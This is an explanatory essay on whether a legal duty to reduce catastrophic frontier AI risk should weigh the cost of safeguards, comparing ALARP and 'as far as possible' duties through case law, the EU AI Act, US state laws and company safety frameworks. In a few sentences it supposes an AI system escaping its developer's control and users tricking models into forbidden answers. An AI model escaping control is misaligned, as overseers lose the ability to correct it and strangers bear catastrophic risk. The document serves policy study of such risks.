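# Should the duty to reduce catastrophic frontier AI risk take account of cost?

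## The two duties and what each asks of a developer

Safety laws often place a general duty to reduce risk on whoever runs a dangerous activity. Legislators then have to decide when a company has done enough, and whether it may leave out a further safeguard because it is too expensive. European law requires manufacturers of medical devices to reduce risk "as far as possible" (AFAP), which the European Commission has read as leaving no room for economic considerations. AFAP is an example of a cost-blind duty, under which expense is no excuse for leaving out a safeguard. British law requires employers to keep workplace risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This is a cost-balanced duty, because it excuses a company from a safeguard whose cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. Governments could write either duty into law for frontier AI, meaning the most capable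 general-purpose AI models at a given time. They have begun to regulate these models partly because the models might help to cause mass death or even human extinction.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model with an expert's knowledge of biology. Its safety staff propose having a second model screen every exchange about pathogens before the answer reaches the user, and hold back anything that could help someone build a weapon. The computing and human reviewers would cost $200 million a year, and the release would be delayed by two months. The managers would rather not do it. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that without screening there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses the model to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and that screening would halve that chance. Screening would then save an average of five lives a year. US regulators value small reductions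 in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved, a sum known as the value of a statistical life. By that measure, the developer would spend $200 million a year on a safety benefit worth $50 million a year.

Under a cost-blind duty, the developer must build the screening despite its $200 million cost, because the screening works and the developer is able to build it. An ordinary cost-benefit test would not require it, since the cost is four times the benefit. ALARP lies between the two. It lets the developer refuse only if the cost is more than a certain multiple of the benefit, called the disproportion factor. The developer may therefore leave the screening out if the factor is three, but must build it if the factor is ten.

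Whether the duties differ here depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000 figure. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, screening saves fifty lives a year, worth $500 million, and every one of these tests requires screening. The duties differ only when a safeguard is expensive relative to the risk it removes, and the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is hard to estimate to within a factor of ten.

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and safety is "freedom from unacceptable risk". The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), written by a working group of device certifiers and industry associations, gives all three definitions. In the example, the hazard is the model's knowledge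 of pathogens. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, here a 1 in 20,000 chance of the epidemic. The duty holder is the person or company that must reduce the risk, such as a mine owner, a factory employer, a device manufacturer or, in a frontier AI law, the developer. Because safety requires only that no unacceptable risk remains, a safe product can still carry some risk, and neither duty requires anyone to reduce it to zero.

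### Edwards and the weighing of risk against sacrifice

The leading statement of the British test comes from a case about a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery surface that does not bind to the material around it, and nobody could have found it by inspection. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, but the owner could escape liability by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach. The National Coal Board, which had taken over the country's mines, argued that if it had to prop this road against invisible defects, it would have to prop every road in every mine. The claimant's lawyers replied that expense was no defence and that evidence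 about it was inadmissible.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the trial judge found for the Board. The Court of Appeal reversed him but still treated cost as relevant. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible" and implies a computation, in which the owner weighs the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". An owner who shows a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice", has a defence. The owner has to judge both as they stood before the accident.

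The Board lost because it had no evidence to weigh. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a British legal advice organisation, records that the Board's officials had never considered whether propping this road was reasonably practicable, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the safety trade press, therefore argues that Asquith's test did not decide the case, because the judges had no evidence of risk or sacrifice to compare. That seems right as history, but Asquith's phrase has still become the standard definition. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes him in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* and treats ALARP and the wording usual in statutes, "so far as is reasonably practicable", as interchangeable outside formal legal documents.

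For an AI developer, the burden of proof could matter as much as the multiple. A company that had never estimated what the screening system would cost or achieve would be in breach, as the Coal Board was, without any need to compare the two.

The three judges in *Edwards* disagreed about what to weigh. Asquith was prepared to consider either the single road or the mines as a whole, and found the Board's evidence inadequate on both. Lord Justice Singleton considered only the road where Edwards died, which was four hundred yards long and already secure along about half its length. Lord Justice Tucker looked mainly at that road but also took account of everything else the owner had to do. He suggested that the Board might have escaped liability with evidence of a plan to secure all its roads in order of priority. A frontier developer would face the same difficulty. Comparing cost with risk for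 screening biology questions on one model may well give the opposite result from comparing them for screening every dangerous subject on every model the company runs.

Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have, a remark that HSE still quotes. On that view, the disproportion factor rises with the risk. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which deals with hazardous installations, a duty holder must subtract its own savings from the cost to find the sacrifice, which is then compared with the risk. If the screening system spared the developer $30 million in expected losses, the sacrifice would be $170 million. The same document says that the disproportion must be gross, but that the regulator's guidelines do not define "gross".

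There is some doubt about whether "gross" belongs in the test. *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) concerned a woman who had lost hearing after years of work in a knitting factory. The noise reached about 86 decibels, below the 90 that an official code of practice treated as the limit. The Factories Act 1961 required her employer to keep the workplace safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal found for her, and said that an employer who relies on cost must show "at least a substantial disproportion" between cost and risk. The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two. In the leading judgment, Lord Mance called the demand for substantial disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute's words "reasonably practicable", and his objection presumably applies to "gross" disproportion too.

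This is weak authority for dropping the word. Mance had already concluded that the workplace was safe by the standards of its day, so he did not need to decide whether the disproportion must be gross. Lord Dyson, who agreed with the result, expressly adopted the two paragraphs of Mance's reasoning before the remark about a gloss, but not the remark itself. Lord Kerr, dissenting, held that the disproportion must be gross. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* nonetheless reported the case as establishing that it need not be. Parklane Plowden's *Walsh v CP Hart Sons Ltd*, a barristers' note on a 2020 case, suggests that the High Court was still working through the rival formulas nine years later. These included Asquith's "gross disproportion", an earlier judge's plain "disproportionate", and Lord Reid's warning that, with lives at stake, a court should not lightly call a practicable precaution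 unreasonable.

This dispute could decide the outcome in the screening example. A cost of four times the benefit is disproportionate, and perhaps substantially so, but nothing in these cases settles whether it is grossly disproportionate.

### What "as far as possible" means for a device maker

British courts have also long recognised a duty that ignores cost. Some statutes require whatever is "practicable", rather than "reasonably practicable". Lord Diplock explained in *Haigh v Charles W Ireland* (1974) that under such a statute a factory occupier must take every physically practicable step, however great the cost in money, time and effort. EU medical device law imposes a similar duty in different words.

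The 2012 European edition of the device standard, EN ISO 14971:2012, included annexes listing where the standard departed from EU law. The standard allowed manufacturers to use ALARP, but according to the annexes, EU law required them to reduce risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". Manufacturers and notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices for the European market, therefore could not use ALARP to take account of economic considerations.

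Read literally, this leaves a manufacturer wondering where to stop, since there is nearly always another alarm or test to add. The annexes do set a limit, because they let a manufacturer omit a further control that would not improve safety. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group wanted more than that. In a paper that the Commission had not accepted, it pointed out that the preamble to the main device directive called for attention to "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection", and warned that limitless risk reduction could make devices too expensive for many patients. Yet the group did not ask for ALARP to be restored, and it advised that manufacturers must not trade safety off against business interests. On the plain text of the annexes, the developer in the example has no argument for omitting screening, because screening improves safety.

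The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines reducing risks "as far as possible" as reducing them "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", which changes what a manufacturer can argue. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, the legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) illustrate this with an example from the guidance to the device standard. An electrosurgical unit uses electric current to operate on tissue, and a manufacturer can make it less dangerous by lowering its power. But below a certain level the unit stops being effective, and the patient bears the remaining risks of surgery without benefit. The manufacturer does not have to lower the power that far, because doing so would worsen the benefit-risk ratio. This limit does not depend on what the reduction would cost.

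The ratio can also require a manufacturer to keep a device off the market, even after it has reduced every risk as far as possible, because the benefits do not justify the risk that remains. Asquith's scale sets no such limit. It weighs the burden of a safeguard against the risk that the safeguard removes, so a developer could adopt every safeguard whose burden is not grossly disproportionate and pass the test with a large risk remaining. British regulators deal with this by treating some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefit, but that is a separate idea from ALARP.

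### Three things people call cost

So far, "cost" has mostly meant the developer's money. People who debate these duties also use the word for two other losses, which the duties do not treat alike.

The most obvious loss is the developer's own, which is $200 million a year for screening and two months of sales. Users and society lose too. A screening system that blocks weapons work will also block some vaccine researchers who ask the same questions for good reasons, which also harms the people their vaccines would have protected. A safeguard can also create new dangers. The screening system might record every answer it holds back so that the developer can check its accuracy, and someone might steal that collection of the most harmful things the model has ever produced. The developer's staff might also trust the screen and grow careless about everything else.

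Under ALARP, the developer's money and time count; Asquith named both. New risks created by a precaution also count. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), another mining case, a rare and undetectable geological fault brought down a roof and killed a man. The House of Lords excused the owner from propping every roof in the mine. Lord Reid noted that the danger was very rare and that the expense would have been considerable, though not prohibitive. He added that the props would not have given anything like complete protection and would have given the miners a false sense of security.

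It is less clear whether benefits lost to other people count as a cost. Asquith's "money, time or trouble" describes what the owner gives up. If customers leave because the model refuses too many questions, the developer loses money, but if a patient never gets a vaccine, that loss does not appear in the developer's accounts. There is a reasonable argument that such losses still count. Reid would have required a practicable precaution unless it was unreasonable "in the whole circumstances", a broad test, and Mance thought in *Baker* that reasonable practicability very largely follows the ordinary law of negligence. Under that law, according to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, courts consider how a precaution affects the usefulness of the activity, along with the precaution's cost and the likelihood and severity of the harm. But under ALARP the burden of proof is on the duty holder, so a developer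 that relied on lost vaccines would have to prove that loss.

AFAP does not let a developer count its own financial costs when deciding which safeguards to adopt. New risks do count, so a manufacturer may leave out a control that adds more danger than it removes. Whether lost benefits count depends on the text of the law. Under the 2017 definition they do, because a safeguard that ruins a product's usefulness worsens its benefit-risk ratio. Where a law uses the phrase without that definition, Fraser and Bello y Villarino infer that its drafters meant to exclude lost benefits. As EU device law now defines it, AFAP therefore excludes only one kind of cost, and it differs from ALARP mainly over whether the developer's money and time count.

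However, a financial cost can become a lost benefit, as when a safeguard makes a device so expensive that hospitals stop buying it. The guidance to the device standard accepts that a control can make a device too expensive and therefore unavailable, but warns manufacturers against using economics to justify unnecessary risk. Delay is even harder to classify. A two-month delay loses the developer revenue and also makes a vaccine researcher wait. If a less careful competitor uses the time to win the market, the delay arguably creates a new risk as well. A developer under a cost-blind duty would have good reason to cite the researcher and the competitor and leave out the revenue. A regulator that wanted to keep the duty cost-blind would have to test those claims one by one.

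### Why frontier AI is unlike a mine or a pacemaker

Courts and regulators developed both duties for hazards that can do only limited harm. A roof fall kills the people underneath it, and a faulty pacemaker can kill the patients who carry that model, whose number the manufacturer roughly knows. The 100,000 deaths in the screening example were a simplification. An engineered pathogen, or an AI system that escapes its developer's control, could kill more. The worst case is human extinction, which would kill everyone alive and, on many views, also deprive the world of everyone who would have lived afterwards. Asquith's comparison assumes that a judge can tell whether the risk is "insignificant" beside the sacrifice. It is not obvious how to do that when the probability is tiny and the harm has no upper bound.

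A frontier developer also has no record of accidents from which to estimate the probability, because no AI system has yet caused mass death. Its 1 in 10,000 is a judgement, and a colleague could put the figure ten times higher. Glassy slants, by contrast, were rare but known to the mining industry, and witnesses had seen some in the road where Edwards died. The evidence on factory noise was better still. In 1982 Pretty Polly, one of the other employers in *Baker*, had an internal table that put the risk of hearing damage from exposure to 85 decibels at 1 per cent after five years and 10 per cent after forty. Even with figures like those available, the UK Supreme Court split three to two over whether the employer had done enough.

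That ignorance makes either duty hard to apply. ALARP puts the burden of proving gross disproportion on the developer, so a strict court might hold that a company unable to measure the risk can never meet it. A lenient court might accept whatever estimate the company offers. Under AFAP the developer may stop adding controls once more of them would not improve safety, but that is hard to show for a danger nobody has observed. Fraser and Bello y Villarino make a related point about AI uses that EU law classes as high-risk, such as systems that affect access to jobs and education. They say the risks are unpredictable and it is always possible to add "just one more" measure.

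The last difference is who bears the risk. A patient with a pacemaker both bears its risks and gets its benefits, usually after talking to a doctor, so a benefit-risk ratio makes good sense. Edwards at least earned wages from the mine. The victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would mostly be strangers to the developer. Many would never have used the model, and none could have protected themselves by switching to a safer product. For a frontier model, the ratio compares a benefit to one group with a risk of death to another, and the definition in the Medical Device Regulation gives no guidance on how to weigh them.

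## What frontier AI laws and company policies now say about cost

No frontier AI law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risk as far as possible, or as low as reasonably practicable. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly left developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, write the decision down and keep to it. The laws contain little about the cost of safeguards. The EU has enacted one provision close to an "as far as possible" duty, but it covers other kinds of AI.

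### Feasible for hiring software, acceptable for frontier models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had used "as far as possible", the phrase from medical device law, but legislators changed it during negotiations. If anything, the new wording makes it harder for a company to reject a safeguard because of its cost, since a safeguard the company could build is technically feasible even if the company would rather not pay for it.

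Other parts of Article 9 are less strict. The article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by supplying technical information. It also mentions an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures, and the remaining risk need only be "judged to be acceptable". A provider's lawyers could argue that any of these phrases allows cost to be considered, most plausibly "reasonably". The central phrase takes no account of cost, but it is too early to be sure that a court would read the whole article that way.

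Courts will not get the chance soon, because the EU fast-tracked an amendment to postpone the high-risk rules before they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing from the law firm White & Case. The rules for listed uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The rules for AI inside regulated products follow in August 2028.

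Even then, Article 9 would not require the screening system in the earlier example. A general-purpose chatbot does not become a high-risk system because it can provide detailed information about pathogens. If another company turned the model into a hiring tool, Article 9 would normally apply to that company, and only for the hiring tool.

The frontier developer's own duty is in Article 55, which requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The duties on these providers came into force on 2 August 2025, according to ALLAI's policy analysis *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Article 55 does not specify how far a provider must mitigate a risk, or whether expense matters. So from late 2027 an exam-marking tool will be under a stricter duty, on paper, than a model that might help someone kill 100,000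 people. This is partly because the Commission drafted Article 9 before ChatGPT existed, and the legislators added the rules on general-purpose models late, leaving the detail to a code of practice.

ALLAI describes that code as voluntary, but also as the default way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign it in 2025 and has to show compliance by other means. The code's Safety and Security chapter, which independent experts drafted, covers catastrophic risk (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Commitment 4 requires companies that sign to specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria", use them to determine whether a model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead. Commitment 5 requires "appropriate safety mitigations along the entire model lifecycle" to ensure that the risks are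 acceptable. The chapter defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for dealing with the risk, and does not include price in the definition.

Proportionality looks like a more promising basis for considering cost. The Act requires the code's measures to be "proportionate to the risks", and Samwald and colleagues adopt that as a principle. But they mainly use it to decide how closely a company must examine a risk and how much it must document. They do not ask anyone to compare the price of a safeguard with the lives it would save. A developer could still argue that spending $200 million a year against a small risk is disproportionate, and a court might be receptive because proportionality is a general principle of EU law.

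Unlike AFAP and ALARP, the Code's test depends on how much risk the developer has decided to accept. Suppose the developer in the example had decided to accept a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an epidemic on that scale. Without screening the chance is 1 in 10,000, so the model passes, and the developer can leave the screening out even if it costs almost nothing. ALARP would not allow that, since the cost of a nearly free safeguard cannot be grossly disproportionate. If the developer had instead set the limit at 1 in 15,000, the model would fail without screening and pass with it, at 1 in 20,000. The developer would then have to build the screening, find something else that works as well, or keep the model off the market, regardless of the $200 million cost.

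Reducing risk only to an acceptable level is normal in risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes mitigation in general as reducing risk "until acceptability is reached". Under the Code, unusually, the developer decides what level is acceptable. The developer is expected to justify that level and include a safety margin, and the Commission's AI Office can object, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit. A company that thought screening too expensive could therefore set the level high enough to make screening unnecessary, without mentioning cost. The Code makes no allowance for cost once a risk exceeds the acceptable level, but it doesn't specify whether a developer may consider cost when setting that level.

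### American laws that enforce the company's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not set a level to which developers must reduce that risk.

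California can, however, fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If the developer in the example had promised screening and then dropped it to save $200 million a year, it might think the fine worth paying. If it had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, dropping screening might not be a violation.

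New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Both laws, like California's, require disclosure rather than a given amount of risk reduction, and none of the three addresses cost. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, but would need a standard from outside these laws to judge whether the framework was good enough.

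State legislators have tried to go further. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act forbade the release of a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but later amendments removed the ban. American courts usually judge what is reasonable partly by the burden of the precaution, so both duties would have balanced cost against risk, without the wide margin that ALARP demands. People can still sue for negligence, but only after a model has injured them, and a court would then weigh cost in much the same way.

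### What the companies have promised

The state laws hold developers to their own frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks matters. Under most of them, a company must have stronger safeguards in place when tests show that a model has reached a certain capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found such capability thresholds in nine companies' policies.

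The companies describe their required safeguards in loose terms. OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Stelling and colleagues quote wording from several other companies. Anthropic's May 2025 policy committed it to reducing interim risk "to acceptable levels", and Meta aimed for "moderate levels" without defining moderate. xAI wrote that it had "appropriate" information security standards and that it might temporarily shut down a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable". Some of this wording has since changed. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and in November OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now requires safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

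None of these phrases mentions the price of a safeguard or rules out considering it. A manager could count the $200 million when applying "sufficiently" or "acceptable", and an outsider would not know. xAI's "unjustifiable" comes closest to a balancing test, since a risk can be justified only by what is gained from taking it. Meta wrote that it hoped its approach would encourage research on quantifying "risks and benefits", which also suggests weighing risk, though against the model's usefulness rather than the company's expenses. OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them judge their safeguards against what competitors do.

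Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

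The frameworks did especially badly on risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Every company scored below 25 per cent on it, and most scored below 10. Several companies set a threshold for severity. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. But no company combined severity with probability. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would far exceed both thresholds, but a reader could not tell from either framework whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of it each year was acceptable.

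Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance defines acceptable risk implicitly, through the safeguards it chooses. That makes the choice hard for others to challenge. They also found no company that set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users can trick the model into giving forbidden answers. Many companies hedged important decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

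Stelling and colleagues graded only documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety document that its framework had promised. The grading also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, since nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop these practices. The documents are still the right thing to grade for the present question, because a Californian official who wants to fine a developer for breaking its framework has to start from the text, and a phrase like "as appropriate" gives that official very little to enforce.

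### Proposals in Washington and London

The United States has no federal frontier AI law yet. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's report that month, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that the bill would also count $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe. Both figures match those in California's law.

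The word "imminent" makes that test hard to meet. The model in the example would cause ten deaths a year on average without screening, but a lawyer would struggle to call a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an epidemic imminent. The test also covers when the government may step in, not how much a developer must do beforehand. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part.

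Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reports that some senators were debating a broader duty, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers are taking "reasonable steps to prevent harm". If Congress passed that wording, and courts read "reasonable" as they do in negligence cases, the duty would balance cost against risk and apply before anyone was hurt. A developer could then presumably argue that spending $200 million on screening went beyond reasonable steps.

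Britain has no frontier AI law either, although ALARP is a British idea. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the gap in November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten weaknesses in the country's arrangements, the first of which is "Missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept and which safeguards it needs. This differs from the European and American approach, in which the developer makes the first decision and often the final one.

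The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also suggested "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm", as one of five approaches that might have to work together. The report's summary states this duty without qualification. Read literally, it is even stricter than AFAP, because a developer that had done everything possible would still be in breach if harm followed. The MPs are unlikely to have meant that. British safety statutes usually attach "so far as is reasonably practicable" to such duties, and whoever drafts the bill will have to decide whether to do so here.

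The government has not made that choice. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI in an exchange published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). They are human control at every level, transparency about risks, independent verification, and "AI for good", which Burnham explained as maximising the benefit "while closing down the risks". None of them sets a level of risk reduction or mentions what safeguards cost.

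Britain may already have a duty that takes account of cost and unintentionally covers some AI developers. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its business does not expose people outside its workforce to health or safety risks. Parliament was thinking of factories and building sites, but the wording is general, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that releasing a model can expose the public to risk in the Act's sense, which is far from certain. If the court agreed, the Act would require the company to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

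## The case for a duty that ignores cost

The writers below who want stricter control of frontier AI ask for halts, limits on risk or a different burden of proof, rather than AFAP. But several of their arguments support a duty that ignores cost, as do the reasons American legislators gave for passing laws of this kind for factories and air pollution.

### No second attempt after extinction

Governments tolerate some accidents in most industries, partly because a company can compensate the victims' families and partly because everyone can learn from what went wrong. After the Coal Board lost in court over Joseph Edwards's death, other mine owners knew what judges expected of them. Collman, Rogero and Brewer give the example of cars in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which they wrote in their own names in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute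 (MIRI), a non-profit. Manufacturers mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Many people died in the meantime, but society could survive the delay because car crashes do not end civilisation, whereas the three think frontier AI could.

A cost test depends on people correcting its errors after accidents. If a regulator values lives too low, or a developer underestimates a risk, the next accident usually exposes the mistake. An accident that caused extinction would leave nobody to correct it. A law that demanded too many safeguards would waste money, but the legislature could amend it the following year.

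One objection is that most AI disasters would not cause extinction. Governments would learn a great deal from an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, for example. Even if the loss is irreversible, a cost-balanced duty can give it enormous weight by using a high disproportion factor.

A defender of the cost-blind duty can reply that a developer rarely knows in advance which disaster a safeguard will prevent. A screening system that stops a pathogen capable of killing 100,000 people may also stop one that would kill far more. Even if a developer gave catastrophes extra weight when comparing costs and benefits, it would still have to multiply that weight by a probability, which is a guess for an event that has never happened. This reply is convincing for engineered pathogens and for AI systems that escape control, but much less so for a safeguard against bank fraud, where the worst outcome is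 limited. It therefore supports a cost-blind duty for a few dangers, but not for everything a developer does.

### Savings for the developer, risk for strangers

The developer in the example saves $200 million a year by leaving out the screening system, while strangers face a higher risk of an epidemic. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, calls AI risk an economic externality, meaning a cost that a business imposes on people outside it. He compares AI companies with fossil fuel producers and with thalidomide-era drug companies, which found it profitable to ignore harm to others. If the duty takes account of cost, the developer can use its own saving as a reason for endangering people who get none of it.

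But economists usually correct an externality by making the company count the harm to others in full, and a cost-balanced duty does that. ALARP then tilts the comparison further towards safety. The developer will also pass much of the expense on to customers. Bengio also wants decision-makers to weigh "both the pros and the cons", and concludes that it may be worth finding a cure for cancer a little later to control the risks.

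When Congress was debating the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, Senator Yarborough accepted that consumers would pay for safer workplaces. But when people called safety too expensive, he asked "too expensive for whom?" and described a worker who loses a hand and a widow raising children on a meager allowance. The question is harder for an AI developer to answer, because the victims of an epidemic caused with its model, unlike employees, never agreed to work for it.

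Strangers' lack of consent is a good reason to protect them more than an ordinary cost-benefit test would. But a large disproportion factor could also give them that protection, so this argument alone does not show that the duty should ignore cost.

### Cotton dust and the meaning of "feasible"

The law that Yarborough co-sponsored requires the Secretary of Labor, when setting limits on toxic materials at work, to choose the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that no employee will suffer material damage to health. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets these limits for the Secretary, applied this rule to cotton dust. The dust causes byssinosis, a lung disease, and at least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, or 1 in 12, had its most disabling form. OSHA limited dust to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air in yarn production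 and 750 in weaving. It estimated that compliance would cost the industry $656.5 million.

The industry challenged the standard in the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). The mill owners argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the standard's costs and its benefits, and lost by five votes to three. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, cited several dictionaries to show that "feasible" meant "capable of being done". He held that Congress had already struck the balance between costs and benefits by placing workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA citations, interpreted the ruling as forbidding any weighing of costs against benefits, which its own precedent had required.

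Cost still matters more under this law than "capable of being done" suggests. A standard must address a significant risk. The U.S. Supreme Court also suggested that OSHA might not be able to demand five respirators where one would protect a worker just as well. Above all, "feasible" means economically as well as technically possible. The Court accepted OSHA's finding that some marginal mills might close but that the industry as a whole would stay profitable and competitive. It left open whether OSHA could impose a standard that threatened the long-term profitability of a whole industry.

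By this test, the developer in the example would have to build the screening, since $200 million a year would not ruin the frontier AI industry. A safeguard that made every frontier model unprofitable might not be "feasible". Foreign competition could also make ruin more likely for AI developers than it was for the mills. OSHA's consultants noted that trade agreements limiting textile imports softened the effect of higher prices, but frontier developers have no similar protection.

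The 1970 law also differs from AFAP in requiring an agency to set a numerical limit, after hearings and studies, that the mills must then meet. AFAP puts an open-ended duty on the company, which must work out for itself when it has done enough. *Donovan* shows that a legislature can exclude cost-benefit analysis and have a court uphold its choice. It provides much less evidence about whether a developer could apply such a duty without an agency to set a limit.

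### What cost estimates are worth

Legislators may also distrust what companies tell them about cost. The company that would pay for a safeguard usually knows the most about its price and about the danger, and it gains by overstating the price and understating the danger. In the cotton dust hearings, Hovan Hocutt, who worked for a maker of dust-control equipment and was one of the industry's two cost experts, said under questioning that nearly all his information was confidential and that he could not substantiate his figures. OSHA still adopted the two experts' estimate of $543 million for engineering controls because it had nothing better.

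The estimate was far too high. *Five rules that save workers lives*, by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a 1983 study that put the actual capital cost at $245 million, compared with the $550 million predicted. OSHA (1985) reported that mills had met the limits with modern, more productive machinery, at a lower cost than anyone had first predicted. By then both the industry's trade association and the textile workers' union wanted to leave the limits unchanged.

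Industry exaggeration cannot fully explain the overestimate, because OSHA's own consultants had estimated that the engineering controls would cost $1.1 billion. OSHA suspected at the time that even the lower estimate was too high, since it ignored new technology and the mills' routine replacement of old machines. The economist Viscusi (1985) found that the standard had improved workers' health as expected and cost much less than predicted, but that its cost still far exceeded estimates of the value of the results. Opponents of duties that ignore cost can fairly cite the cotton dust standard as an example of wasted money.

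Estimates of risk can be too low for similar reasons. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets' seals warned that it was too cold to fly. Their managers first agreed, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. Collman and colleagues argue that AI companies have a strong incentive to play down risk, since an honest estimate would discourage investors and might make policymakers ask whether the companies should exist.

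A duty that ignores cost gives a developer no reason to inflate the price of a safeguard, but the developer can still exaggerate by claiming that nobody can build it. Hocutt did this too. He considered it technologically impractical to get dust below 500 micrograms in spinning or 1,000 in weaving. OSHA set the limits at 200 and 750, and the mills met both.

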